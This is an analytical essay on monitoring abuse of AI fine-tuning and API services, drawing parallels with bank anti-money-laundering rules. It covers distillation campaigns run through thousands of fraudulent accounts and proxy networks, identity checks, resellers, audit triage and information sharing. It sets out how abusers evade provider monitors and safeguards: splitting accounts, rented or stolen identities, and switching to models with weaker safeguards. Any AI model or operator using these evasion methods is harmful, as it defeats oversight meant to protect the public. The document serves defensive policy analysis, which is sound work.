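Abusers who expect a provider to monitor accounts can split their work across several accounts, replace closed ones, use someone else's account, or switch to a model that no provider monitors. They may have a replacement ready the same day an account is closed, whereas a closure can ruin an honest business. Money launderers have had decades to adapt to banks' monitoring in similar ways, and the evidence on how much they did so is mixed.

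### Launderers after the rules tightened

Customers could get around each layer of bank monitoring in the United States by involving more people or more places. To avoid daily totals, people used several banks, as Ratzlaf did, or came back on other days. Rules that follow one customer for weeks can miss a family that uses three people's accounts. People can also put money into something other than a bank account, such as a house.

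Dutch records from 2005 to 2019 show how money laundering groups changed after the European Union announced stricter rules in May 2015. The records connect people and companies through family, work, ownership and shared bank accounts, and police and court files show which groups had links to laundering. After the announcement, the laundering groups grew faster than groups with no criminal record, and they included more companies and more foreign nationals. Individual launderers also had more direct connections than before.

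This fits the idea that tighter rules push launderers to spread their activity, but it is weak evidence that the rules caused the change. The data contain only 7 to 17 laundering groups in any year, groups involved in other crimes also grew, and much else changed in Europe after 2015. The sample also began with transactions that had already been reported, so it probably leaves out the most careful launderers. The direction of the change still matters for monitoring, because launderers normally want few connections, since every partner can make a mistake or talk to the police. If account-level monitoring forces an operation to involve more people, network-level monitoring has more connections to detect.

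American property rules provide a better test because they applied only in some places. In January 2016, FinCEN ordered title insurance companies to identify the real owners of companies that bought expensive homes in Manhattan and Miami-Dade without a mortgage. (Lenders already checked buyers who borrowed.) According to ProMarket (2018), the first orders covered purchases of at least $3 million in New York City and $1 million in Miami-Dade. FinCEN later added 20 more counties and lowered the thresholds.

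An early study by Hundtofte and Rantala found that all-cash purchases by companies fell by about 70%. Overall sales in Miami-Dade barely moved, according to the Miami Herald. The researchers suggested that buyers who had used shell companies to stay anonymous may have found other ways to buy, which would be a clear case of adaptation. But Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, examined the same data over a longer period and found no lasting effect on the number, value or share of such purchases. They think the 70% fall probably came from a mistake in how the earlier study identified corporate buyers.

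Collin and colleagues also looked for signs of evasion. If buyers were dodging the rule, prices should have bunched just below the threshold, as they do in response to New York's taxes on property sales, but the researchers found no such bunching. Buyers also did not switch to trusts, which the orders did not cover, or to mortgages from foreign or disreputable banks. The researchers favor the explanation that launderers had little to fear, because some title companies may not have complied fully and the authorities had not publicly linked any seizure or criminal investigation to the data.

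A lack of visible evasion can therefore mean that nobody fears the rule. A provider that sees no change in behaviour after introducing account-level monitoring may still have abusers. Stronger rules may work better. Collin and colleagues cite a study of Singapore, where people linked to offshore shell companies paid less for property after the government limited cross-border cash and tightened the rules for estate agents.

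### Three companies and 24,000 accounts

The best-documented adaptation to an AI provider's monitoring involves distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but it counted more than 16 million exchanges between the companies and Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

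The companies collected Claude's answers and trained their own models on them rather than abusing a fine-tuning service, so no provider's checks on fine-tuning jobs applied. The case is still relevant because it shows what well-funded customers do when a provider closes their accounts.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted | What identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors | Technical details of requests, which led to particular researchers |
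| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and vision | Technical details that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Technical details, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so volume alone would not have exposed a typical account. A single prompt's content would not have exposed it either. Anthropic's example is a prompt instructing Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which many honest customers also want. The prompt became suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

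The companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

The campaigns could also change direction quickly. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A provider that took the 30 days an American bank normally has to report a suspicion would have been far too late.

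### How Anthropic linked the accounts

Anthropic connected the accounts through their IP addresses, the technical details attached to requests, and signs that the accounts ran on the same systems. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods, sent requests in identical patterns and coordinated their timing. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

An abuser who divides work among many accounts leaves less evidence in each one but has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose each account has an independent 1% chance of exposing its operator, perhaps through a reused payment card. The chance of at least one such mistake is 63% with 100 accounts and 95% with 300. If the accounts have enough in common, one mistake can expose them all.

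Linking accounts also produces false alarms, and their number grows quickly as the provider gains customers. A provider with 100,000 accounts has about five billion pairs. Even if only one unrelated pair in a million shares a suspicious feature, the provider will find about 5,000 false links. The provider can require several shared features before it acts, but honest accounts may share several too, as when students on the same course use the same university network, upload the same practice dataset and start their jobs in the same hour before a deadline.

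Proxy networks make it harder to link accounts because they carry many real requests from unrelated people. In tests by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, this kind of harmless traffic made pooling across accounts less effective.

This account of the campaigns comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying Claude. The company also used the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described a sceptical reaction, partly because Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books. At that point, Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three companies. Critics mostly questioned Anthropic's right to complain, not whether the accounts existed.

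A joint advisory on distillation by the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) supports the central claim. It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of companies, and GPT, Gemini and Grok to the list of targets. But Anthropic has not published the account records outsiders would need to check how many of the 24,000 accounts it linked correctly.

### Larger campaigns later in 2026

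Abuse continued after the account bans, and in September 2026 Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Alibaba ran the largest, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. It used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first pool, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so competing companies were apparently using the same proxy services.

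The campaigns spread their traffic very differently.

| Operation | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | About 3,500 | About 3 million | 860 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | About 1,500 | About 400,000 | 13 |
| Moonshot AI, over ten days | 5,380 | About 300,000 | 6 |

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for customers who use far more than their subscription would suggest. Those checks might have caught Alibaba's accounts, but Xiaomi's and Moonshot's averages were well within what an ordinary customer sends.

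Moonshot's traffic also looked ordinary because it came from real customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot gave Claude's answers to people who thought they were using its own Kimi model, and saved some of those answers for training. SenseTime, another of the seven, bought records of other people's Claude conversations from data vendors, so Anthropic had no SenseTime account to close for those conversations.

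Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to the organization behind them, so it can act against the whole operation instead of one account at a time. It has also made Claude's answers less useful to copy, partly by having the model summarize its reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the fall to limits on access to Claude's reasoning.

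The estimate covers only the distillers that Anthropic has recognized. Still, the largest improvement Anthropic has reported came from making each account less valuable to an abuser, not from closing accounts. A fine-tuning provider could similarly reduce what an abuser gains from any job that gets through by making models harder to corrupt, for instance by adding safety examples to every customer's training data.

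The American agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This would be worse for wrongly suspected customers than an open refusal, because they would get poorer answers without knowing why and so have no reason to appeal.

### The price of another identity

Since banned customers come back, the usual response is to make returning expensive. Suppose a project needs 100 accounts. Raising the price of a usable identity from $5 to $200 (both invented figures) would raise the total from $500 to $20,000. That would probably deter a lone scammer who hoped to make a few thousand dollars, but it would not deter a large company. At the higher price, replacing Alibaba's pool of nearly 5,000 accounts would cost about $1 million, which is little compared with the cost of developing a leading AI model.

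Fine-tuning abuse may need far fewer accounts than distillation, which weakens this defence. Distillers wanted millions of answers, but the models in Stanford HAI's brief lost most of their refusals after training on ten examples, so an abuser might need only one successful job. Suppose the provider catches each abusive job with probability d, regardless of earlier attempts, and closes the account each time. The abuser then needs 1/(1 − d) accounts on average to get one job through, which costs c/(1 − d) if each identity costs c.

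| Share of abusive jobs caught | Accounts needed, on average | Cost at $5 each | Cost at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 2.3 | $11 | $455 |
| 90% | 10 | $50 | $2,000 |
| 99% | 100 | $500 | $20,000 |

If a monitor performs like Egler and colleagues' best auditor, which caught about 56%, even expensive identities add only a few hundred dollars to the abuser's costs. The invented project with 100 accounts corresponds to a monitor that catches 99% of attempts. Raising the price of an identity therefore has little effect unless the monitor is good.

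The calculation may understate the cost, because a second attempt with similar data will probably fail for the same reason as the first, especially if the provider compares each new customer's upload with those it has already refused. It may also overstate the cost, because an abuser may learn something from each refusal.

Making new accounts more expensive for abusers also burdens honest customers, unless the provider chooses the method carefully. A $200 fee would cost 10,000 honest customers $2 million in total. An identity check is better because an honest customer already has a passport and loses only a few minutes, while an abuser who needs a second identity has to buy, steal or rent one. A deposit that the provider returns after some months of normal use would have a similar effect, though students would find it harder to pay than companies would.

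Giving established customers faster approval and larger limits can deter abuse, because an abuser who loses an established account needs months to replace it. But these benefits also make established accounts more attractive to steal.

### What an identity check establishes

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says the company may ask for business verification, identity verification or both before a customer can use certain products, features or models. A business has to supply details such as its legal name, address and tax identifier. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that when OpenAI introduced its checks on organizations in April 2025, one government ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. This limit of about four organizations a year per ID made it harder to run many accounts but didn't affect most honest customers.

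Anthropic requires a physical government ID and a selfie from users it checks, and it refuses photocopies, digital IDs and student cards. A contractor, Persona, holds the images. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that the checks cover selected users and a few use cases that Anthropic has not specified. TechRadar reported that some users were worried about what would happen to their data.

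Anthropic may also require identification when it sees signs of abuse, such as unauthorized resale or use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Most honest customers avoid this check, but abusers also need no ID until they raise suspicion. In fine-tuning, that suspicion could come after the provider has released the model.

In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often exploited those routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Students, independent researchers and founders of new companies are also among the honest customers who will find it hardest to prove who they are and what they do.

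Banks do more than check passports to verify their customers. A passport check can show a provider who uploaded a set of account-security emails, but not whether that person works for the bank whose style the emails follow. Business verification would be more likely to expose a fraudster who submits the same job as the bank, because the fraudster would have to show a connection to a real company.

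The person using an account may also not be the one who passed the check. Anthropic describes proxy services that open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use stolen API keys (the passwords that let a customer's software reach a model). In one case, criminals used a company's stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A stricter check at signup would not have helped, because the customer was real. A monitor that compared the account's activity with its past activity might have detected the change, but the right response would have been to warn the company and replace the key rather than ban the account.

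Someone could also pass an identity check honestly and then rent out the account. Money launderers already pay people for the use of their bank accounts. A rented identity is harder to detect than a forged one because the documents are genuine and the owner will confirm them if asked. The provider would have to notice that the account's activity doesn't fit its owner, for example when a retired teacher starts training models for a payment company.

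A case from May 2026 suggests that new identities are still easy to obtain. Anthropic banned a platform that gave life-science researchers access to Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. The operator returned within days and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

Governments have considered putting similar duties on companies that rent out computing power. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained certain large AI models. An abuser turned away by every model provider would then still have to identify themselves to a cloud company.

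The reporting duty would reveal little about fine-tuning, which takes far less computing power than training a large model from scratch. The identity checks would cover smaller customers, but only foreign ones who rented from an American company. A stolen or rented identity could also satisfy these checks, just as it could satisfy the AI providers' own.

### Resellers and correspondent banks

AI companies also sell access to their models through other firms, so a provider may know nothing about the person who uses its model. Banks have the same problem in correspondent banking, where one bank holds an account for another and handles payments for that bank's customers. The first bank can see the payments but usually not much about the people behind them, so it has to judge whether the second bank checks its customers properly. American law generally forbids banks to hold accounts for foreign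 banks with no physical presence in any country, because it's unlikely that anyone is supervising them.

Cloud companies that sell a provider's models under contract, such as Microsoft and AWS, know their own customers and run their own checks for abuse. The proxy services in the distillation campaigns, by contrast, broke the provider's terms and made money by hiding who their customers were. The NSA, CISA and FBI also describe aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one service and automatically obscure information about the users.

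Account-level monitoring can be badly misleading when the account belongs to a reseller. Anthropic found one account that was passing on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers and had exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. If those customers were treated as one, they would look like a single extremely active user with unusually varied interests. If one of a reseller's twelve customers is abusive, requests from the other eleven dilute the evidence, and closing the account cuts off all twelve.

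OpenAI already lets businesses attach a stable code to each end user's requests without revealing the user's name, and a provider could require resellers to do the same. But a dishonest reseller could attach any codes it liked. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to itself, apparently to collect its users' conversations with American models. The provider would therefore also have to find out who owned the reseller and check whether the supposed users behaved like separate people.

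These checks cost money, and a small reseller may not bring in enough to pay for them. Many banks closed the accounts of money transmitters for similar reasons. If AI providers do the same to small resellers, the resellers' honest customers will lose access too.

When a customer fine-tunes an OpenAI model through Microsoft, Microsoft checks the job, so the reseller may hold the most useful evidence. Someone OpenAI has already banned could look like any other new customer to Microsoft.

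### Models that need no account

An abuser can avoid providers' account checks by using their own computers to fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. No provider then sees the training data, tests the result or can withdraw the model.

Illicit distillation may make this option more attractive. Anthropic argues that such distillation lets companies build models nearly as capable as the best ones and release them without comparable safeguards. If a company publishes the weights of such a model, a monitoring failure at one provider can help abusers who never had an account there.

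Displacement reduces the benefit of monitoring but need not eliminate it. Suppose a provider turns away 100 equally dangerous abusers. If 40 give up and 60 switch to an open model that is 70% as useful to them, total harm falls by 58%. If 90 switch and the open model is 95% as useful, it falls by less than 15%. Honest customers would face the same false alarms in both cases, but monitoring would prevent only about a quarter as much harm in the second.

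In some of Anthropic's cases, people turned to models with weaker safeguards. Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. A researcher studying dangerous bird flu viruses used only two of Anthropic's less capable models, because strict filters protected the better ones. Anthropic estimates that those two models gave limited, mostly clerical help. The banned life-science platform used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse.

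In the bird flu case, the safeguards apparently reduced the help the researcher got, though they did not stop the work. But Anthropic could describe the people in these cases only because they kept using its models. Anyone who moved to an open model on a private computer would have disappeared from its records, so the cases probably understate how often this happens.

How easily an abuser can move also depends on the purpose of the fine-tuning. A contractor who wants to plant a harmful behaviour in a client's model has to use the provider that the client has chosen. Someone who wants a model that will answer dangerous questions can use any model that knows the answers. Account-level monitoring is most useful against that person when the provider's models are much better at the dangerous task than any model the person could download.

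## How could a provider combine the levels?

A provider that monitors at several levels must decide which checks to apply to every customer and which to only some. The table compares five designs for a provider with 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a year, ten of them abusive. Its audit figures assume a monitor as good as Egler and colleagues' best auditor.

| Design | What it catches | What it costs | Whom it wrongly blocks |
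|---|---|---|---|
| Item filters alone | Openly harmful data | Almost nothing per job | Customers who need harmful text, such as people who build filters |
| An audit of every job | About 5.6 of the ten abusive jobs | 10,000 audits and about 106 investigations | About 100 honest jobs |
| Account scores that decide which jobs to audit | About 3.4 of the ten, if the score works as assumed below | 500 audits, about eight investigations, and records on every customer | About five honest jobs |
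| Fine-tuning only for vetted customers | Abusers who cannot pass the vetting | A check of every applicant | Honest applicants who cannot prove who they are or what they do |
| Light entry checks and close monitoring in use | Abuse that shows in prompts and answers | Monitoring for as long as the model runs | Honest businesses whose products already depend on the model |

Item filters cost so little to run that a provider should keep them in every design. The other four differ mainly in when they stop an abuser and who is harmed by their mistakes.

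Vetting can look more accurate than it is because the honest customers it turns away never submit jobs, so they aren't counted as false alarms. If vetting excluded 5% of honest customers, and they would have run jobs at the same rate as everyone else, it would prevent about 500 honest jobs a year, five times as many honest jobs as an audit of every job would flag. OpenAI currently limits new jobs to organizations that have recently used a fine-tuned model. This rule resembles vetting, but it selects customers by past use rather than by checking who they are, so it gives no evidence of how well vetting works.

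Closely monitoring a customized model while it is in use works well against abuse that needs many answers, such as a scam with thousands of messages, because the provider can step in after the first few. It works much less well against a customer who wants one dangerous set of instructions, because the harm may be complete before anyone reads the flag. It also requires the provider to host the model.

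### Choosing which jobs to audit

Suppose the provider gives each account a risk score and audits only the 500 jobs from the riskiest accounts, and that those jobs include six of the ten abusive ones. This is a fairly demanding assumption, because 500 jobs chosen at random would include only 0.5 abusive jobs on average. It is not absurd, since the simulated banks in Project Hertha found 44% of criminal accounts among the riskiest 1%, but those banks had labelled examples of past crimes to learn from.

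If the audit catches 56.2% of abusive jobs and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, it will catch about 3.4 of the 6 abusive jobs (6 × 0.562) and wrongly flag about five of the 494 legitimate ones (494 × 0.01). About 41% of flags will then be correct, compared with 5% when the provider audits everything.

Auditing the other 9,500 jobs would catch about 2.2 more abusive jobs and raise about 95 more false alarms, or 42 for each extra catch. Auditing the chosen 500 raises about 1.5 false alarms for each catch. Whether the extra audits are worthwhile depends on how much harm an abusive model could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, delaying 42 customers to catch it may be justified.

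The 3.4 figure is also based on the assumption that the audit works equally well on the six abusive jobs the score picks and the four it misses. The audit may work better on either group.

| | Abusive jobs caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every job | 5.6 | 100 | 5% |
| Audit 500 jobs, with unrelated errors | 3.4 | 5 | 41% |
| Audit 500 jobs, and the score and audit miss the same abusers | 5.6 | 5 | 53% |
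| Audit 500 jobs, and they miss different abusers as far as possible | 1.6 | 5 | 25% |
| Audit 500 jobs, and the same honest customers look suspicious to both | 3.4 | Up to 100 | As low as 3% |

If the score and the audit fail on the same cases, every abusive job that the audit could catch is among the 500. Choosing jobs by account then catches as many abusers as auditing every job. But four abusers get past both checks, and more audits would not find them. Shared failures do more damage in a system that stops a job when either check raises a flag. Such a system would catch about 8.2 of the ten abusers if the errors were unrelated, but only six if the failures were shared.

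Both checks seem likely to miss skilled abusers, because someone careful enough to disguise the data will probably also take care with the account. By contrast, the fraudster who copies a bank's account-security emails may have a very suspicious account, but an audit will clear the job. If the provider uses the account score only to send jobs to the auditor, it will notice this customer and then approve the model. When the account evidence is strong, the provider therefore needs to send the case to a human reviewer or request proof of a connection to the bank, even if the audit clears the job.

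A provider could also audit every job and use the account score to set the threshold for action. An audit score of 7 might be enough to hold a job from an account with a troubling history, while a job from a long-standing customer would need a 9. This approach might still catch abusers whose accounts look clean. It costs more than auditing 500 jobs, though simple audits are cheap. It would probably work better than using the account score to decide which jobs to audit, but nobody has tested either approach.

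### Matching the response to the evidence

The earlier comparison of harms implies that an action is worthwhile once the chance of abuse exceeds C / (C + H), where C is the cost to an honest customer and H is the harm the action prevents. Suppose a delay costs an honest customer $1,000, closing the account costs $200,000, and either would prevent $50,000 of harm. The delay is justified once the chance of abuse exceeds about 2%, but closing the account is justified only once it exceeds 80%.

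Egler and colleagues gave their auditor a scale that a provider could adapt. A score of 3 or 4 means low risk, 5 or 6 means some potential for misuse in limited situations, and 7 or 8 means clear evidence of problematic responses. These scores describe the model, so even a 10 does not show what the customer intended, and the stronger responses in the table also need other evidence.

| Response | Evidence that should suffice |
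|---|---|
| Delay the job for a second audit | One audit score of 7 or more, or a 5 or 6 from a high-risk account |
| Ask for an explanation | A second audit that agrees, or account evidence that does not fit the stated purpose |
| Human review | An explanation that is missing or fails a check, or an audit score of 9 or 10 |
| Limit the trained model | Harmful behaviour that a reviewer can reproduce, whatever its cause |
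| Suspend the account | Serious harm or a clear attempt at it, plus separate evidence of intent that a reviewer has confirmed |

A delay should last only hours, because most customers delayed on such weak evidence will be honest. The second audit could use a different AI model, which might not repeat the first one's mistake. When given only the data and the ability to question the models, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of abusive cases at a 1% false positive rate, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 20.3%. The study did not show whether the two make different mistakes.

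A provider could limit a trained model by filtering its answers more strictly, capping daily prompts or blocking one kind of request. These limits suit a customer whose training data accidentally weakened the model's safeguards, because the customer can still use the model for its intended task. The customer's other models should keep running.

Before suspending an account, the provider should check that the evidence comes from independent sources, since one repeated mistake by the auditor can produce several flags. A rejected upload followed by a disguised version of the same data is much stronger evidence of abuse. An emergency may justify suspending the account first, for instance when someone is using a model to help with an ongoing attack, but a person should then review the case within a day or so.

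Human review is more useful when account scores have already narrowed down which jobs to audit. Suppose reviewers dismiss 90% of false alarms and 10% of correct flags, as in the earlier example. Of the eight or so jobs flagged among the 500 audited, about three abusive jobs and, on average, half an honest one would remain. A flag that survived review would then be strong enough evidence to limit a model, though this estimate rests on several assumed figures.

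### What banks may tell each other

If one provider suspends an abuser, the abuser can apply to another, so providers have reason to share what they know. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American banks do this for suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. According to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), the programme is voluntary and protects banks from liability for sharing such information with other registered institutions.

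In June 2026, FinCEN confirmed that banks could also share information about suspected fraud. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's examples include IP addresses, security camera footage, logins from distant places, and several accounts with similar identifying details. Most of these have an obvious counterpart at an AI provider.

A bank may send another bank information about a person without any reason to think that person is a customer there. McDermott explains that the recipient may use the information to decide whether to open or keep an account. But a bank need not file a suspicious activity report just because another bank has asked it for information, according to Compliance Alliance's *Heard it Through the FI Portal*.

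Sharing information can also help honest customers. Subject to Inquiry's *FinCEN Director Blanco Comments on Section 314(b)'s New Guidance* (2020) notes that a bank may learn enough from another bank to decide not to report a transaction that first looked suspicious. For instance, the second bank might confirm that a large transfer came from the sale of a house.

Daniel Stipano, a former OCC official, said in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that no court had ever tested the legal protection for sharing, and that a court might reject FinCEN's view that it covers fraud. That uncertainty may be one reason so few suspicious activity reports mention sharing.

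### What AI companies share

The nearest equivalent for AI companies is an information-sharing agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it in March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. Poisoned training data and attempts to bypass safeguards both qualify, so members could share at least some evidence of fine-tuning abuse.

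Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as profiling threat actors, testing models and improving misuse detection. The published list does not mention deciding whether to accept or keep a customer, a use that section 314(b) expressly allows. The agreement therefore seems better suited to helping companies recognize abuse than to sharing names.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and safety procedures. It says these exchanges helped members improve their systems but doesn't measure the improvement. The forum plans to pilot sharing with other AI companies. For now, a smaller fine-tuning service outside the forum could be the easiest place for a banned customer to go.

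Members have also used the forum to combat distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information to detect distillation. Anthropic also sends technical indicators to cloud companies and authorities.

### Competition law

Competition law makes rivals cautious about working together, especially if they might agree to refuse the same customers. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been conservative even in discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), which quotes this testimony, argues that companies' lawyers will not let researchers contact their counterparts while the law is unclear. American agencies withdrew their general guidelines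 on collaboration in late 2024, and a company that asks for an opinion on its own plan may wait months.

There is a precedent in cybersecurity. In 2014 the same agencies said competition law should not block legitimate sharing of cyber threat information. Congress wrote that protection into law the following year, because the agencies' statement could not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law.

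A U.S. Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, would create a similar exemption for companies that exchange information about certain AI security risks in good faith. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove its good faith, and recipients would need internal controls to keep the information from other uses. The exemption would not permit boycotts or exchanges of price information. A Just Security article supports the bill, but its authors advised the bill's sponsors.

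The bill would help with only some fine-tuning abuse. It covers weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI, and theft or misuse of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. A model that writes convincing scam emails would probably fall outside it. Two providers could safely exchange evidence about a customer, but the ban on boycotts means they could not agree that both will turn the customer away. Each would have to decide for itself, which is also good for the customer.

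The bill's more controversial part would let companies agree to delay or limit AI development after notifying the Justice Department. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation while seeking exemptions for such agreements, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Most of the competition experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for coordinated slowdowns but thought agency guidance would help. These objections apply much less to sharing evidence of abuse, which does not require anyone to slow down or sell less. Congress could pass the evidence-sharing part separately.

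### When one company's mistake spreads

If providers share flags, one wrong flag can shut a customer out of the whole industry. Suppose five providers each wrongly flag 1% of honest customers, and their errors are independent. If each provider acts only on its own flags, an honest customer who applies to all five has about a one in ten billion chance of being refused everywhere. If every provider refuses anyone that any of the five has flagged, that chance rises to about 5%.

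Shared flags can appear to confirm each other. If one provider warns two others and both add the warning to their records, a fourth may see three companies that suspect the same customer, although only one examined a job. Each provider should therefore record who made the original observation and what they saw. A recipient should treat the warning as a reason to audit the customer's next job, not as grounds for suspension. If the customer wins an appeal, the first provider should send a correction to everyone it warned.

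Companies can limit the loss of privacy by sharing as little as possible. A provider that finds a harmful dataset could describe the pattern and share the technical details of the account without sending the dataset, which may contain a third party's private information. Replacing email addresses with scrambled codes gives some protection, but the codes are not anonymous, because they are useful only if a recipient can recognize addresses it already holds.

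### Should the law require reports?

Banks must tell the government about customers they suspect, and lawmakers could give AI providers the same duty. One argument is that a government agency could connect cases at companies that do not share information, and compare them with police and intelligence records that providers may not see. The duty would also apply to companies that prefer not to look for abuse because each case they find is bad publicity. Competition law might be less of an obstacle too, since providers would report to the government instead of to rivals.

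Most of the arguments against mandatory reporting come from the banks' experience. If the law punishes missed abuse but not needless reports, providers will report too much, as Takáts's model predicts. In the example with 10,000 jobs, a provider that reported every audit flag would send about 106 reports, only five or six of them about abuse. The government would also receive private information about the other hundred or so customers, possibly including their training data, and a secrecy rule like the one for banks would stop the provider from telling them.

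A reportable event is harder to define for fine-tuning than for cash transactions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things. It also argues that companies will share less voluntarily if sharing can trigger a duty to report, and that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports. The forum represents companies that would have to comply, but the millions of suspicious activity reports that nobody follows up support its first point.

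None of the main American proposals described here would create a duty to report suspicious customers. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Both bills focus more on the developer's conduct than the customer's. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cloud companies came closer to a bank-style duty, but it applied to foreign customers who trained large models.

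A narrow duty would avoid the worst of these problems. The law could require providers to report only serious cases, such as attempts to build weapons or attack infrastructure, and only after a person had confirmed them. Each report would explain the evidence, and the agency would tell the provider whether the report was useful. Lawmakers should first find out how many such cases there are. If providers see only a handful a year, a phone number at the right agency may work as well as a reporting system. For ordinary fraud and accidental damage, the public would learn more from published statistics than from confidential reports.

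### How a provider could test its own system

An AI provider can estimate its detection rate by planting abusive customization jobs and counting how many its monitors catch. Staff or outside testers would submit the jobs through ordinary accounts, without telling reviewers which ones were planted, and delete the resulting models afterwards.

Planting more jobs gives a more precise estimate of the detection rate. If the monitors caught 28 out of 50, the detection rate would be 56%, but the true rate for jobs of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 69%. With 400 planted jobs and the same detection rate, the range would narrow to about 51% to 61%. The planted accounts also need realistic histories, because an abusive job from an account opened that morning tests only whether the provider distrusts new accounts.

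The provider should run each planted job through the audit, even when the account score would have let it pass, to see whether the two checks miss the same jobs. It should also plant difficult honest jobs, such as those containing unfamiliar languages, scientific data or violent fiction, to see which kinds of honest customers the monitors wrongly flag. These tests measure detection only for the kinds of abuse that the testers think of.

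Random audits of unflagged accounts can reveal kinds of abuse that nobody expected, but the provider would have to audit many accounts. In the triage example, four abusive jobs remain among the 9,500 that the provider does not audit. If it audited 500 of those at random, it would have only about an 11% chance of catching at least one, and it would raise about five false alarms. Because the audit itself misses many cases, finding nothing in those 500 would still be consistent with the account score having missed as many as 100 abusive jobs among the 9,500.

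Random audits are still worth doing because abusers cannot rely on a clean account to escape them. The audits also give a fair estimate of how often ordinary customers are flagged, provided that people investigate each flag properly. The provider could have specialists examine some of the jobs by hand without seeing the auditor's report, because repeating the same audit cannot expose abuse that it always misses.

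Appeals give a provider evidence about its mistakes. The provider could publish how many customers it delayed, limited or suspended, how many appealed, how many won and how long they waited. Separate figures for small firms, researchers and customers who use less common languages would show whether the mistakes mainly affect a few groups.

The success rate of appeals does not show how many customers were wrongly limited, because some may never appeal. Suppose a provider wrongly limits 100 honest customers, 20 appeal and 15 win. The published figures would show 15 corrected mistakes, while 85 honest customers remained under limits. The provider could estimate how many mistakes go unappealed by having reviewers who had no part in the original decision check a random sample of unappealed cases. An independent auditor, such as the House bill would require, could check both the sample and the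 published figures.
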